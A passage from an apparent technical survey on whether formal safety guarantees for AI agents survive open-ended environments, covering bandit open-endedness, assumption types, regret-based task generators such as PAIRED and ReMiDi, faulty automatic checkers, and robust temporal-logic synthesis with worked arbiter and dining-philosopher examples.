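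Their alternative applies to bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on an unknown parameter θ. They define the bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ as the least information about θ that the choice of action must contain to earn it:

B(ρ) = inf { I(θ; a) : the expected reward of a is at least ρ }

Here a is the action, I is mutual information, and the infimum is over all ways of choosing a. An environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average bit-equivalent of its rewards grow linearly with time. No bandit with a finite number n of actions is open-ended, because specifying an action takes at most log n units of information.

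Even this stricter definition does not support the claim. Zhu and Van Roy construct an open-ended bandit with an infinite list of features, each with a value drawn once from a normal distribution with mean −1 and variance 1. At each step the agent chooses finitely many features and receives the sum of their values plus noise. About one feature in six has a positive value, so the agent has to learn which ones to include, and it can always increase its reward by learning about more of them. A variant in which every reward is 0 or 1 is also open-ended. In both, θ and the rule for rewards never change, so the assumption that they stay fixed always holds. The result covers only bandits, which have no state for the agent's actions to change.

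*A Matter of Time* (2026) goes further and reserves strong open-endedness for systems that alter the effective rules by which future states become reachable. The maze generator doesn't qualify. In a strongly open-ended system, any assumption that those rules stay the same fails by definition. Other assumptions may still hold. For example, a generator could add keys, one-way passages and flooded rooms without moving any walls.

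Other pessimistic results sound similar but establish something different. The closest is in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026), which argues that safety inevitably decays in a society of AI agents that keeps evolving in complete isolation. The argument depends on the isolation, and the paper recommends outside feedback as a remedy. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general algorithm can decide whether a property of a self-modifying program will survive its next modification, but adds that such programs are not necessarily unsafe. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Roman Yampolskiy's argument that nobody can guarantee permanent safety for a superintelligence, partly because nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. Even if he is right, an assumption may still hold without a guarantee.

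### How different assumptions fare

Whether an assumption survives depends on what it restricts and what keeps it true. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists a version of this question as an open problem: which safety properties can stay invariant while an AI system goes through many different updates, and under what assumptions. For environments, we can roughly sort the assumptions.

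| Kind of assumption | Example | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional | Situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution | Incompatible with novelty |
| Finite list of types | Every obstacle is a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian | Exposed |
| Numerical bound | No maze has more than 100 junctions | Exposed |
| Physical law | A car cannot change position without crossing the space between | Survives in the physical world |
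| Enforced interface rule | The two requests never reach the arbiter together | Survives while the enforcement works |

Only the distributional assumption, that situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, fails by definition. If it held, a model fixed at time t would do equally well, on average, on every later situation, but novelty requires the model to do worse on some of them. This argument depends on independence, so it doesn't apply to the room temperatures, which keep the same distribution forever but each depend on the last. Some guarantees tolerate a limited shift in the distribution, with a tradeoff.

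Novelty puts a list or bound at risk only if it affects what that list or bound restricts. The toy generator exceeds the bound of 100 junctions at maze 101, but it never violates the assumption that each junction has two branches. A designer who knows how an environment generates novelty can therefore sometimes tell which bounds will fail and keep the others.

Physical laws apply even to things that nobody has yet imagined, but they rule out fairly little, and a specification may need a stronger assumption to be realizable. "A car can always stop within 30 metres" is a numerical bound rather than a physical law, and it can fail on ice. In a simulator, the laws of motion are themselves code, so a generator with access to that code can change them.

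An enforced rule can be much more specific. AlphaGo never placed a stone on an occupied point, however inventive it became, because the rules of Go do not allow it. In the arbiter example, a designer could add a small circuit that holds back r₁ whenever r₀ is present. The assumption □¬(r₀ ∧ r₁) would then hold at the arbiter's inputs whatever the clients did, although client 1 might wait a long time. The designer would have to trust the circuit instead of the clients. An interface rule without such a mechanism is much less secure. For example, Chapar's proof assumed reliable communication, which UDP does not enforce.

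Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, see well-defined interfaces as typical of formal verification's traditional successes, such as device drivers and the protocols that keep a computer's caches consistent. The designer can let the environment do anything at the interface, subject to a few constraints. Similarly, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that the correctness of traditional software is relative to a fixed and known model of the machine, while a robot's designer knows its environment only partly.

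### The vocabulary problem

An assumption is a formula over a fixed set of variables, so it cannot distinguish between situations in which those variables take the same values. The arbiter's contract uses four variables, r₀, r₁, g₀ and g₁. No assumption over these four can rule out a third client that is connected directly to the shared resource, bypassing the arbiter. The trace can then satisfy both A and G while two clients use the resource at once, and a monitor that checks A will not detect a violation.

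If an incomplete list of obstacles includes a category "other", the designer can assume that "other" never occurs, and a monitor can detect when it does. The vocabulary problem is different because it arises when no variable registers the new thing, or when the variables register it as something familiar. In 1960, software at the North American air defence command mistook a moonrise for Soviet missiles coming over the horizon. Brian Cantwell Smith used the case in 1985 to warn that "there will always be another moon-rise", according to a post to the Humanist Discussion Group.

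Economists met a related difficulty when they tried to model contracts between people who cannot foresee everything. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a man who commissions a house without foreseeing that city regulations will rule out his planned driveway. He does not know about the problem, and it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. They propose three conditions on an agent who is unaware of an event:

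- She does not know that the event is true, and does not know that she does not know it.
- She never knows that she is unaware of that particular event.
- She is also unaware of the possibility of being unaware of it.

Standard models usually also assume that an agent knows whatever is true in every state of the model. Together with the three conditions, this rules out unawareness. The agent never knows that she is unaware of the event, so the statement "she does not know that she is unaware of it" is true in every state, and she therefore knows it. But if she were unaware of her unawareness, she could not know this statement. So she is not unaware of her unawareness, and by the last condition she is not unaware of the event.

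*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) accepts the proof but disputes the title's conclusion, because the proof relies on the conditions holding at every state of the model. That dispute is about how to represent what a person knows. The limit on assumptions is simpler and does not depend on how that dispute is resolved, because it follows from what a formula over fixed variables can distinguish.

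Designers of open-world systems may be unable to list every relevant variable. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can precisely define all the variables that matter to an autonomous car in rush-hour traffic. Even with the right variables, allowing every combination of their values would probably produce too many false alarms for verification to be useful. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) suggests that a formal treatment could build on Ibeling and Icard's work on causal reasoning with an unknown number of variables.

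A designer can reduce the need to anticipate every kind of object by choosing variables that represent an object's presence without classifying it. Seshia and colleagues give the example of requiring a moving car to keep a minimum distance from any other object. This requirement covers a fallen tree as well as another car, even if the designer never thought of fallen trees. But the car can respond only to what its sensors detect, so the variables still omit any object the sensors miss.

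## How automatically generated tasks break assumptions

The toy maze generator adds a junction to each maze no matter which agent has to solve it. Many current task generators (programs that produce tasks for AI agents) respond to the agent's performance, and some also write new rules. During training, the generator is part of the agent's environment, so a certificate for the agent has to assume something about the tasks the generator will produce.

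### From POET to language-model pipelines

Early task generators came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions from observations) by trial and error from rewards. POET, from 2019, built terrain for a simulated two-dimensional walker. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) describes how POET created many new terrains, tested every agent in a population on each, and discarded terrains using a manually chosen reward threshold.

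Their own method, PAIRED, replaces the threshold with a comparison between two agents. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters θ, such as the positions of the walls and the goal in a maze. Each setting of θ is a level. Training repeats four steps:

1. An adversary, which is itself a learning program, chooses θ.
2. The agent in training (the protagonist) and a second agent (the antagonist) each attempt the level several times.
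3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's best reward.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this difference, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. It gets the most reward from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot, so the mazes get harder as the protagonist improves.

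Later methods don't use an antagonist. Prioritized level replay draws random levels, estimates how much better the agent could do on each, and keeps the highest-scoring levels for training. ACCEL does the same but also makes small edits to the levels it has kept. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) presents ATLAS, which applies both methods to pairs of a level and a task, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Most random pairs are impossible, for example because the task mentions a red door and the level has no doors. ATLAS relies on the scores to favour solvable pairs. It doesn't guarantee that a pair is solvable, since that might require solving it first.

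Newer pipelines use language models to write the tasks and the programs that check them. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) describes WorkForge, one of the larger pipelines. Domain experts first describe a workflow, such as testing students on a unit and explaining their mistakes. A software agent then finds real files that fit the workflow and assembles them into a workspace. The pipeline extracts checkable facts from the files and uses them to write an instruction, a hidden solution plan and two kinds of checker. Code tests exact values and the state of files, and a language model scores open-ended work from 0 to 10 on each criterion.

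WorkForge produced 16,665 tasks in 40 professional domains, averaging 42 files and 22 grading criteria each. It regenerates any output that has invalid file paths or unsupported components and checks the main factual claims in the hidden plan against the files.

A much smaller pipeline chooses tasks instead of writing them. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) train agents on battles from the game StarCraft. A model takes video of the current policy as input and recommends the next battle. The model sometimes recommends a battle that does not exist, so a second program replaces its name with the most similar one from a fixed list. This repaired every invalid recommendation in their experiments.

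### Regret and the minimax-regret guarantee

PAIRED and its successors belong to a field called unsupervised environment design, whose main guarantee concerns regret. Let U_θ(π) be the expected return of policy π on level θ, meaning its total reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. The regret of π is how far it falls short of the best policy for that level:

Regret_θ(π) = max over π′ of U_θ(π′) − U_θ(π)

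A minimax-regret policy makes its largest regret over a set Θ of levels as small as possible:

r = min over π of max over θ ∈ Θ of Regret_θ(π)

Its regret is then at most r on every level in Θ. In contract form, the assumption is "the level belongs to Θ" and the guarantee is "regret is at most r". Because regret is an expected value, a single trace usually can't refute this guarantee.

For example, a delivery robot might have to choose its speed before it can see the floor. The table shows its return under two policies on two levels, with the regret in brackets.

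| Policy | Clear floor | Cluttered floor | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 (0) | 2 (4) | 4 |
| Slow | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 3 |

If the robot has to commit to one speed, minimax regret selects the slow policy, whose regret is at most 3. If it instead chooses at random, going fast with probability 3/7, its expected regret is 12/7 (about 1.7) on either floor. When an adversary picks the clear floor with probability 4/7, both speeds give the robot the same expected regret. Neither side can then gain by changing only its own strategy, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

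If the robot is placed on a level outside Θ where a conveyor belt carries away anything that moves slowly, the fast policy earns 8 and the slow policy earns −40. The slow policy's regret is 48, and the randomizing robot's is about 27. The bounds of 3 and 12/7 are still correct for the two floors in Θ, but they don't apply to the conveyor-belt level. If the designer had included that level in Θ, the fast policy would have been the better single choice, with a largest regret of 4. Training can't reveal this because the adversary can only propose levels from Θ.

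A policy can have low regret within Θ and still perform badly. For example, if every possible policy crashes the robot on a particular level, they may all have zero regret there. For tasks with a clear division between success and failure, Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable level. They assume that rewards differ less within each class than between the two classes, and that at least one policy succeeds on every solvable level. Any policy that fails on a solvable level then has more regret there than the successful policy has on any level, so it cannot minimize maximum regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still gives this as the field's guarantee, provided that training reaches a Nash equilibrium.

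Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that PAIRED is unlikely to reach an equilibrium, because both sides are neural networks and nobody knows how to ensure that such a game converges. Their alternative, NCC, uses a fixed, finite list of levels and lets the adversary adjust only the probability of each. They prove that NCC approaches a point where neither side can gain more than a little from a small change. This is weaker than a Nash equilibrium, since a large change to the policy might still help. The version they tested departs from the assumptions of the proof because it performed better that way.

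### When training stagnates

Reaching the equilibrium may not be enough either. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. Finding the goal earns 1 and missing it earns −1. The agent can only guess, so its expected return is 0 and its regret is 1, however long it trains. Θ also contains many ordinary mazes, where the goal earns 0.9 and failure earns 0, so regret in those mazes is never above 0.9. A policy that guesses in the T-mazes and fails every ordinary maze therefore satisfies minimax regret. At equilibrium the adversary chooses only the T-mazes, so the agent never practises on the others.

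Beukman and colleagues address this by solving a series of games. After the first equilibrium, the method keeps the policy's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels already chosen, removes those levels, and looks for a minimax-regret policy on the rest. They prove that each round preserves the original bound and never increases the largest regret on the remaining levels.

An approximate version, ReMiDi, was tested on a game with 64 levers, one of which is correct. A correct pull earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and both are multiplied by 10 when the adversary hides the answer. Random guessing with a hidden answer leaves a regret of about 19.7, while regret with a visible answer is at most 2, so an adversary that maximizes regret keeps hiding the answer. When the answer was hidden, an agent trained with prioritized level replay was right about one time in 64, which is the best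 possible. But that agent also failed when the answer was visible, while the ReMiDi agent was always right in that case. Both agents satisfied minimax regret. In a simulated walking task, where the adversary could instead demand an arbitrary action that the agent could not observe, a four-legged robot scored −50 with prioritized level replay and 257 with ReMiDi.

Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments so that some regret would remain under any policy, and they computed regret exactly. They note that stagnation has not been a major problem on earlier benchmarks, partly because practical methods only estimate regret.

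The estimates of regret also have problems. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested two common ones on 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator. Neither reliably identified the levels that the agent could solve only sometimes, and much of the training went to levels it had already mastered. They proposed scoring a level by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate. This score is 0 for a level that the agent always or never solves and highest at p = 1/2. In the lever game, a hidden answer would score only about 0.015, so training would move to visible answers until the agent had mastered them. Training on this score outperformed the regret-based methods in four environments. However, the minimax-regret guarantee no longer applies when the adversary maximizes p(1 − p) instead of regret. Monette and colleagues extended the score to tasks with more than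 two outcomes, but their convergence proof doesn't cover it.

### A generator that looks for failures

Suppose a certificate guarantees that an agent fails on at most one level in a thousand, assuming that levels arrive with their usual frequencies. If a generator finds the levels where the agent fails and uses them half the time, the agent can fail on half its tasks even though every level is still in Θ. The generator has broken only the assumption about frequencies. A certificate that covers each level in Θ separately would still hold.

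Generators do shift the frequencies in this way. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. The cheese was nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner did well on most levels. The researchers varied the share of levels with the cheese elsewhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. The regret-based generators usually selected these levels more often than they occurred in the underlying distribution. In the T-maze experiment of Beukman and colleagues, prioritized level replay eventually almost never chose an ordinary maze.

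### Tasks that depend on the policy

Many statistical guarantees, including standard PAC-Bayes bounds, assume that test environments are independent samples. A generator that responds to the agent breaks this assumption because the next task depends on the current policy, which depends on all earlier tasks.

In the StarCraft pipeline, tasks depend on the policy by design. The video model chooses each task based on recordings of the latest policy, its win rate and a list of earlier tasks. In one case the agents had won none of their battles but had come close, so the model kept them on the same task, and their win rate rose to about 80%. An evaluator would be wrong to treat the sequence of tasks as a random sample of StarCraft battles, because the model selected each one for this policy at that stage of its training.

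Selecting levels by their results can distort a measurement even when the policy stays the same. Suppose an agent solves every level with probability 1/2, and an evaluator runs it ten times on each of 10,000 levels. By chance alone, about 107 levels will show at most one success. If the evaluator reports the results for the worst 100 levels, the success rate will appear to be about 9%, although the true rate is 50% on every level. Rutherford and colleagues guard against this error when they measure an agent's performance on its worst levels by using one set of runs to select the levels and a fresh set to measure the success rate.

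A generator can also change which situations are common, which matters when an agent has to guess something it cannot see. If the goal is on the left in 90% of real T-mazes, the best guess is left, but an agent trained on equal numbers of left-goal and right-goal mazes may learn to guess at random. Beukman and colleagues credit earlier work by Jiang and others with identifying this problem and proposing a correction based on the true distribution. These experiments show that the independence assumption fails, but none involved a formal certificate, so they don't measure how far off a certified bound would be.

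### New objects and new rules

ATLAS can generate tasks nobody has seen before, but only from balls, squares, keys and doors in six colours, with a fixed list of relations between them. A designer could use these limits as the assumption, and every generated task would satisfy it. The fixed list of battles in the StarCraft pipeline works the same way. Both are enforced interface rules, like the circuit that keeps the arbiter's two requests apart.

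Other generators change the rules themselves. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes new tasks under fixed rules from new environments, where the available actions, their effects, the agent's observations or the feedback may differ. It gives EnvScaler and AutoEnv as examples of generators that produce new environments. EnvScaler builds new tool environments by varying the tools and the rules for using them, and AutoEnv generates environments with different rules.

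A new tool could invalidate a certificate. For example, an agent might have tools for reading, writing and deleting files, and a proof that it never deletes anything outside its own folder. The proof depends on the assumption that only the delete tool removes files. A generator then adds a "sync" tool that makes one folder match another, removing any extra files. If the agent uses it on a shared folder, files disappear without the agent using the delete tool. A monitor that watches only for that tool would report nothing, which is another instance of the vocabulary problem.

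There is less evidence of actual damage. Zhang and colleagues write that language agents' performance often collapses when the rules change, but this is a premise of their position paper, not an experimental result. Poor performance also does not imply that an agent has violated a certified property, since the agent may simply be unable to work out how to use a new tool.

### Checkers that are wrong

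A guarantee such as "the agent solves at least 90% of tasks" depends on what counts as solved. When a task generator also writes the checker, the guarantee covers only how often the checker accepts the agent's solutions. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and the checker accepts all the correct solutions and a quarter of the failures. The measured success rate is then 70%, and more testing with the same checker will not reveal the error.

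A generator that adapts to the agent can make the effect of a faulty checker worse. If the checker accepts a random half of the agent's attempts at a task the agent never solves, the task's success rate p appears to be 1/2. That gives the task the highest possible score under p(1 − p), so a generator that uses this score will keep selecting it.

There is some evidence that automatic checkers are unreliable. Pantè and colleagues report that video models were not reliable enough to detect success in OMNI-EPIC, a system in which a language model programs new environments. WorkForge's developers warn that grading criteria not based on the actual files may include invented requirements. They also compared three ways of selecting 1,000 training examples. Training on examples selected by the language-model judge alone led to a score of 11.2 on APEX, a benchmark of professional work, compared with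 10.9 for selection by code alone and 15.4 for selection by both. This suggests that each kind of checker catches something the other misses, but the evidence is indirect because benchmark scores after training do not measure how often the checkers accept bad work.

A mistaken estimate of regret can also make a generator favor the wrong levels. One estimator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested uses the best return so far on a level in place of the best possible return. In a maze game with keys and chests, agents seldom did well by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimator made those levels seem less useful for training. ACCEL with this estimator did worse than training on random levels. Even their theoretical results assume that the reward is correct on rare levels, which they acknowledge may not be true.

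Other aspects of quality are harder to check. According to Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, methods for checking the correctness of generated environments are well established, but methods for assessing their diversity, complexity and fidelity to the real world are not. A task with a perfect checker can still poorly represent the situations an agent will meet after deployment.

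### What generated tests can prove

A generator that finds failures before deployment is very useful. In the cheese experiment, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10% of random levels for training on them to teach the mouse to go to it. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. ACCEL with exact regret remained robust in all three games at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within ε of the minimax regret and can see which level it is on, its expected return is within ε of the best possible under any distribution over Θ.

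A single failure on a level in Θ can also refute the claim that the agent succeeds on every level in Θ, provided the checker is right. The designer can then fix the agent or narrow the claim before anyone relies on it.

Generating more environments does not always improve training. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a pool of 200 environments to train agents that work with images and text. When they increased the number of environment types while keeping the total computing budget the same, performance did not rise steadily and sometimes fell. A selection of 30 environments gave better results than the full pool. This is a limit on what agents learn from variety, and a designer may still want all 200 environments for testing.

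When a generator finds no failures, what a designer can conclude depends on how the levels were chosen. If Θ is finite, everything is deterministic, and each task ends after a known number of steps, running the agent once on every level proves the claim for Θ, but this is seldom practical. If the levels are independent samples from a fixed distribution, 10,000 successes in a row show with 95% confidence that the failure rate under that distribution is below about 0.03%. An adaptive search may be much better at finding failures, but it doesn't support this calculation because its results depend on how it searches, and the designer may not know how likely it was to find a failure that exists.

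The search is also limited to what the generator can produce. When none of the original levels had the cheese away from the corner, prioritized level replay had no such levels to select, and the mouse learned to go to the corner. ACCEL could avoid this only if its edits could move the cheese. The designers had to make that edit possible, and they could because they already knew which failure they were looking for.

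Generated tests widen the set of situations in which someone has tried the system, but this set differs from the certificate's envelope, which is the set of environment behaviours under which a guarantee is proved to hold. Testing a level gives evidence about that level and, with a suitable sampling method, about the distribution it came from. Extending the envelope to untested levels requires a further argument, for example that a small change to a level can have only a small effect on the guarantee.

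## Small violations and small losses in temporal logic

If the environment violates a contract's assumption even slightly during a run, the contract guarantees nothing about that run. Graceful degradation would instead limit how much of the guarantee can be lost for a violation of a given size. To state such a limit, a designer needs a measure of how badly the environment broke the assumption, a measure of how far the system fell short of the guarantee, and a rule that sets the maximum shortfall for each size of violation.

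Engineers who work with continuous quantities often require continuity, meaning that a small change in the input may cause only a small change in the output. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Specification-Centered Robustness*, show why this doesn't carry over to discrete signals. Suppose the output g must stay on forever if the input r is on at the first step, and must stay off forever otherwise. Two runs whose inputs differ only at the first step must then have opposite outputs at every step, so any correct system is as discontinuous as possible. Bloem and colleagues therefore compare how far the inputs depart from A with how far the outputs depart from G. For numerical signals, such as a distance in metres, the departure can be measured by the margin by which a signal misses its limit, but a request is either present or absent, so it has no such margin.

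### Two controllers and one collision

The two-client arbiter is a convenient test. Client 0 requests at step 1, and both clients request at step 2. From step 3 onwards they take turns, with one request per step. Controller P copies each request to its grant, except that in a collision it serves only client 0. Controller Q also copies requests until the first collision, then never grants anything again. The last three columns count the steps so far in which the environment broke A and in which each controller broke G.

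| Step | Requests | P grants | Q grants | Environment errors | P's errors | Q's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r₀ | g₀ | g₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | r₀ and r₁ | g₀ | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | r₁ | g₁ | none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | r₀ | g₀ | none | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | r₀ | g₀ | none | 1 | 1 | 99 |

Both controllers satisfy A → G. Controllers like Q occur in practice. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues report that synthesis tools have given them several systems with a "sulk state" that the system enters at the environment's first mistake and never leaves.

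### Counting errors

The error-counting approach generalizes the last three columns of the table. An error function assigns each trace a number, possibly infinite, that never decreases as the trace gets longer. The designer supplies one function dₑ for the environment and another, dₛ, for the system. An ordinary contract requires dₛ = 0 whenever dₑ = 0. Two further conditions limit the damage when dₑ is above 0:

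- A system is robust if, on every trace where dₑ is finite, dₛ is finite too.
- A system is k-robust if there is a constant d such that dₛ(w) ≤ k·dₑ(w) + d for every finite trace w.

P makes exactly one error per collision, so it is 1-robust with d = 0. No controller can have a smaller k, since every collision forces an error. Q is not robust at all, because a single collision leads to infinitely many errors.

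For systems with finitely many states, Bloem and colleagues prove that every robust system is also k-robust for some k, so losses grow at most linearly with the number of violations. But the k in their proof is the product of the number of states in the controller, the number of states in the automaton that counts errors, and the largest cost of a single error. For a controller with 1,000 states, a counting automaton with 10 states and a cost of 1 per error, the bound is 10,000 errors per violation.

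The constant d permits some errors even when the environment has made none, so a designer must also require the ordinary contract. Even then, the system may make up to k + d errors after the first violation. Bloem and colleagues leave minimizing d to future work, and note only that it need not exceed the number of controller states times the largest cost. Users of a certificate need both k and d to know how many errors one violation can lead to.

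The designer chooses the costs. The controller that grants both clients in a collision makes one error per collision, as P does, so the two tie. If the designer sets the cost of breaking mutual exclusion at 5, P stays 1-robust and the other controller becomes 5-robust. The designer must also decide how to count after an error. In a version of the arbiter where each grant comes one step after its request, suppose a client requests twice in a row and never gets a grant. An automaton that returns to its starting state after the first error drops the second request and counts one error, while one that keeps the second request counts two.

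Losses can fall unevenly even when the ratio is low. Under constant collisions, P serves client 0 at every step and never serves client 1. An arbiter that alternated between the clients during collisions would have the same ratio and probably be fairer.

### Recovery without a fixed ratio

A designer may be content to know that a system recovers, without fixing how many errors it makes on the way. Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues (2012), in *Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY*, extended the synthesis tool RATSY to enforce this for GR(1) specifications. The tool adds two variables. okₑ is false at every step where the environment breaks a safety assumption, and okₛ is false at every step where the system breaks a safety guarantee. The controller must then satisfy

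□◇¬okₛ → □◇¬okₑ

so it may make infinitely many errors only if the environment does. Q fails this condition and P meets it. The controller can never tell whether a violation was the last one, so it has to head back towards normal operation after each of them. The liveness part of the contract stays as before.

Ordinary GR(1) synthesis solves a game with one condition of the form "if this happens infinitely often, so must that". The robust version has two such conditions, which makes the game harder. RATSY's developers measured the difference on arbiters with N clients, with sizes given in lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits.

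| Clients | Ordinary synthesis: size | Ordinary synthesis: seconds | Robust synthesis: size | Robust synthesis: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 0.04 | 501 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 324 | 0.18 | 5,614 | 11.13 |
| 10 | 1,072 | 0.81 | 90,215 | 3,485 |
| 15 | 2,215 | 3.30 | 6.2 million | 26,172 |

With 15 clients, robust synthesis took more than seven hours instead of about three seconds. The size of the result reflects the method more than the task, because a designer could write a robust arbiter for 15 clients by hand in a few lines that always serve the lowest-numbered client that requests. Newer algorithms may improve on these 2012 figures, but the growth with the number of clients is steep.

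In Bloem and colleagues' simulations, the synthesized arbiters behaved much better than the condition requires. The system usually made one error or none while recovering from a single environment error, whereas the proof establishes only that the number is finite.

### When a liveness assumption fails

Liveness violations can't be counted step by step, because they don't happen at any particular step. *Specification-Centered Robustness* therefore counts how many properties fail over the whole run. Its example is the dining philosophers, a standard problem about shared resources. Five philosophers sit at a round table with one chopstick between each neighbouring pair. Each needs two chopsticks to eat, so neighbours can't eat at the same time. The specification assumes that every philosopher who is eating eventually loses her appetite, and guarantees that every hungry philosopher eventually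 eats.

Suppose one philosopher starts eating and stays hungry forever. The number who starve depends on the scheduler:

- If it lets one philosopher eat at a time, the other four starve.
- If it lets fixed pairs eat and waits until both are full, three starve.
- If it lets another philosopher start as soon as two chopsticks are free, only the two neighbours starve.

All three schedulers satisfy the original specification. The one that RATSY produced by ordinary synthesis let three philosophers starve.

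A limit for one failed assumption may not be enough. Bloem and colleagues compare two schedulers for seven philosophers, one that lets two eat at once and one that lets three. If two non-adjacent philosophers never stop eating, five others starve under the first scheduler and four under the second. To distinguish the schedulers, the designer has to add a separate limit for two failures. Each added limit raises the time bound for synthesis, which grows with the kth power of the number of states when there are k conditions.

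The count also depends on how the designer divides up the specification. The designer could merge the five appetite assumptions into one by adding a counter that cycles through the philosophers and returns to its start only when all have lost their appetites in turn. Then a single assumption would fail whether one philosopher or two never stopped eating.

### No loss up to a limit

An error ratio permits some loss for every violation, but in some applications the designer wants no loss while violations remain few. Ehlers and Topcu adapted k-resilience to GR(1) for this purpose. As Bloem and colleagues describe it in their 2014 paper on assumptions in synthesis, a k-resilient system satisfies its full guarantee as long as at most k violations of the safety assumptions occur between quiet periods that are long enough for the system to recover.

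Every controller for this arbiter, including P and Q, has k = 0, because one collision makes G impossible. A system can be resilient only if it has slack. For example, suppose a print server can finish two jobs per step. Its assumption is that at most one job arrives per step, and its guarantee is that it finishes each job in the step when the job arrives or in the next one. Its input port has room for three jobs, so at most three can arrive in a step even when the assumption is violated.

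| Step | Jobs arriving | Jobs finished | Jobs left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If the server takes jobs in order, it meets every deadline here. But if three more jobs arrive at step 3, the server must first finish the two left over. It can then finish only two of the three new jobs by step 4, when all three are due. The server is therefore 2-resilient and needs quiet periods of two steps.

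The figure depends on how the server behaves before anything goes wrong. A server that puts off every job until its deadline also meets the original contract, but it always has a job left over and can absorb only one burst. Synthesis for k-resilience therefore takes possible violations into account when choosing the normal behaviour. If a specification contains several assumptions, tolerating more violations of one may mean tolerating fewer of another. Ehlers and Topcu's method finds all the best available combinations, and the designer chooses among them.

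Counting violations describes the environment only roughly. If a burst arrives at every second step, the server clears its leftover job between bursts and can keep up indefinitely. But there is never a quiet period of two steps, so 2-resilience does not cover the behaviour from the third burst onwards. Conversely, if the port could take 100 jobs, a single violation could break the guarantee.

Some assumptions tolerate any number of violations because the guarantee doesn't depend on them. Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, test for this by removing the assumption and checking whether the specification is still realizable. Designers usually add assumptions only when they need them, so the test seldom finds one that can be removed. When the assumption is needed, a designer may prefer not to fix in advance the number of violations, k, that the controller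 must tolerate. *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers* presents algorithms for controllers that withstand as many unmodelled disturbances as possible. The algorithms take only polynomially more time than ordinary synthesis, and the controllers need no additional memory.

When violations exceed the limit, k-resilience guarantees no more than the original contract does. It covers more environments but doesn't limit the loss in the rest. A print server that shut down permanently after the third burst would still be 2-resilient.

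### Robust LTL

Costs and values of k require judgements that a designer may have no good basis for. Tabuada and Neider (2015), in *Robust Linear Temporal Logic*, avoid them by giving ordinary LTL formulas five truth values instead of two. The value of □p depends on how often p holds:

| Value | When p holds | Strongest formula that is still true |
|---|---|---|
| 1111 | At every step | □p |
| 0111 | At all but finitely many steps | ◇□p |
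| 0011 | Infinitely often, but it also fails infinitely often | □◇p |
| 0001 | At finitely many steps, but at least one | ◇p |
| 0000 | Never | none |

The four digits record whether □p, ◇□p, □◇p and ◇p are true, in that order. 1111 means "true", and the other values are increasingly severe grades of "false". There are five values because formulas built from □ and ◇ alone can express whether p fails never, finitely often or infinitely often, but cannot distinguish one failure from a thousand.

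An implication A ⇒ G has the value 1111 if the value of G is at least as high as that of A. Otherwise it has the value of G. So if A fails only finitely often, the implication still has the value 1111 when G also fails finitely often, but not when G fails infinitely often.

| Controller | Value of A | Value of G | Value of A ⇒ G |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0111 | 0111 | 1111 |
| Q | 0111 | 0001 | 0001 |

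P also gets 1111 on every other trace, because G fails exactly when the clients collide. Q's value varies by trace. If the clients stopped requesting after step 10, Q would make finitely many errors and get 1111. If they collided at step 1 and then requested at every step, it would get 0000, so Q ensures no more than 0000. A value below 1111 still shows which weakened form of the guarantee holds. For example, Q's 0001 on the original trace means that it handled at least one step correctly.

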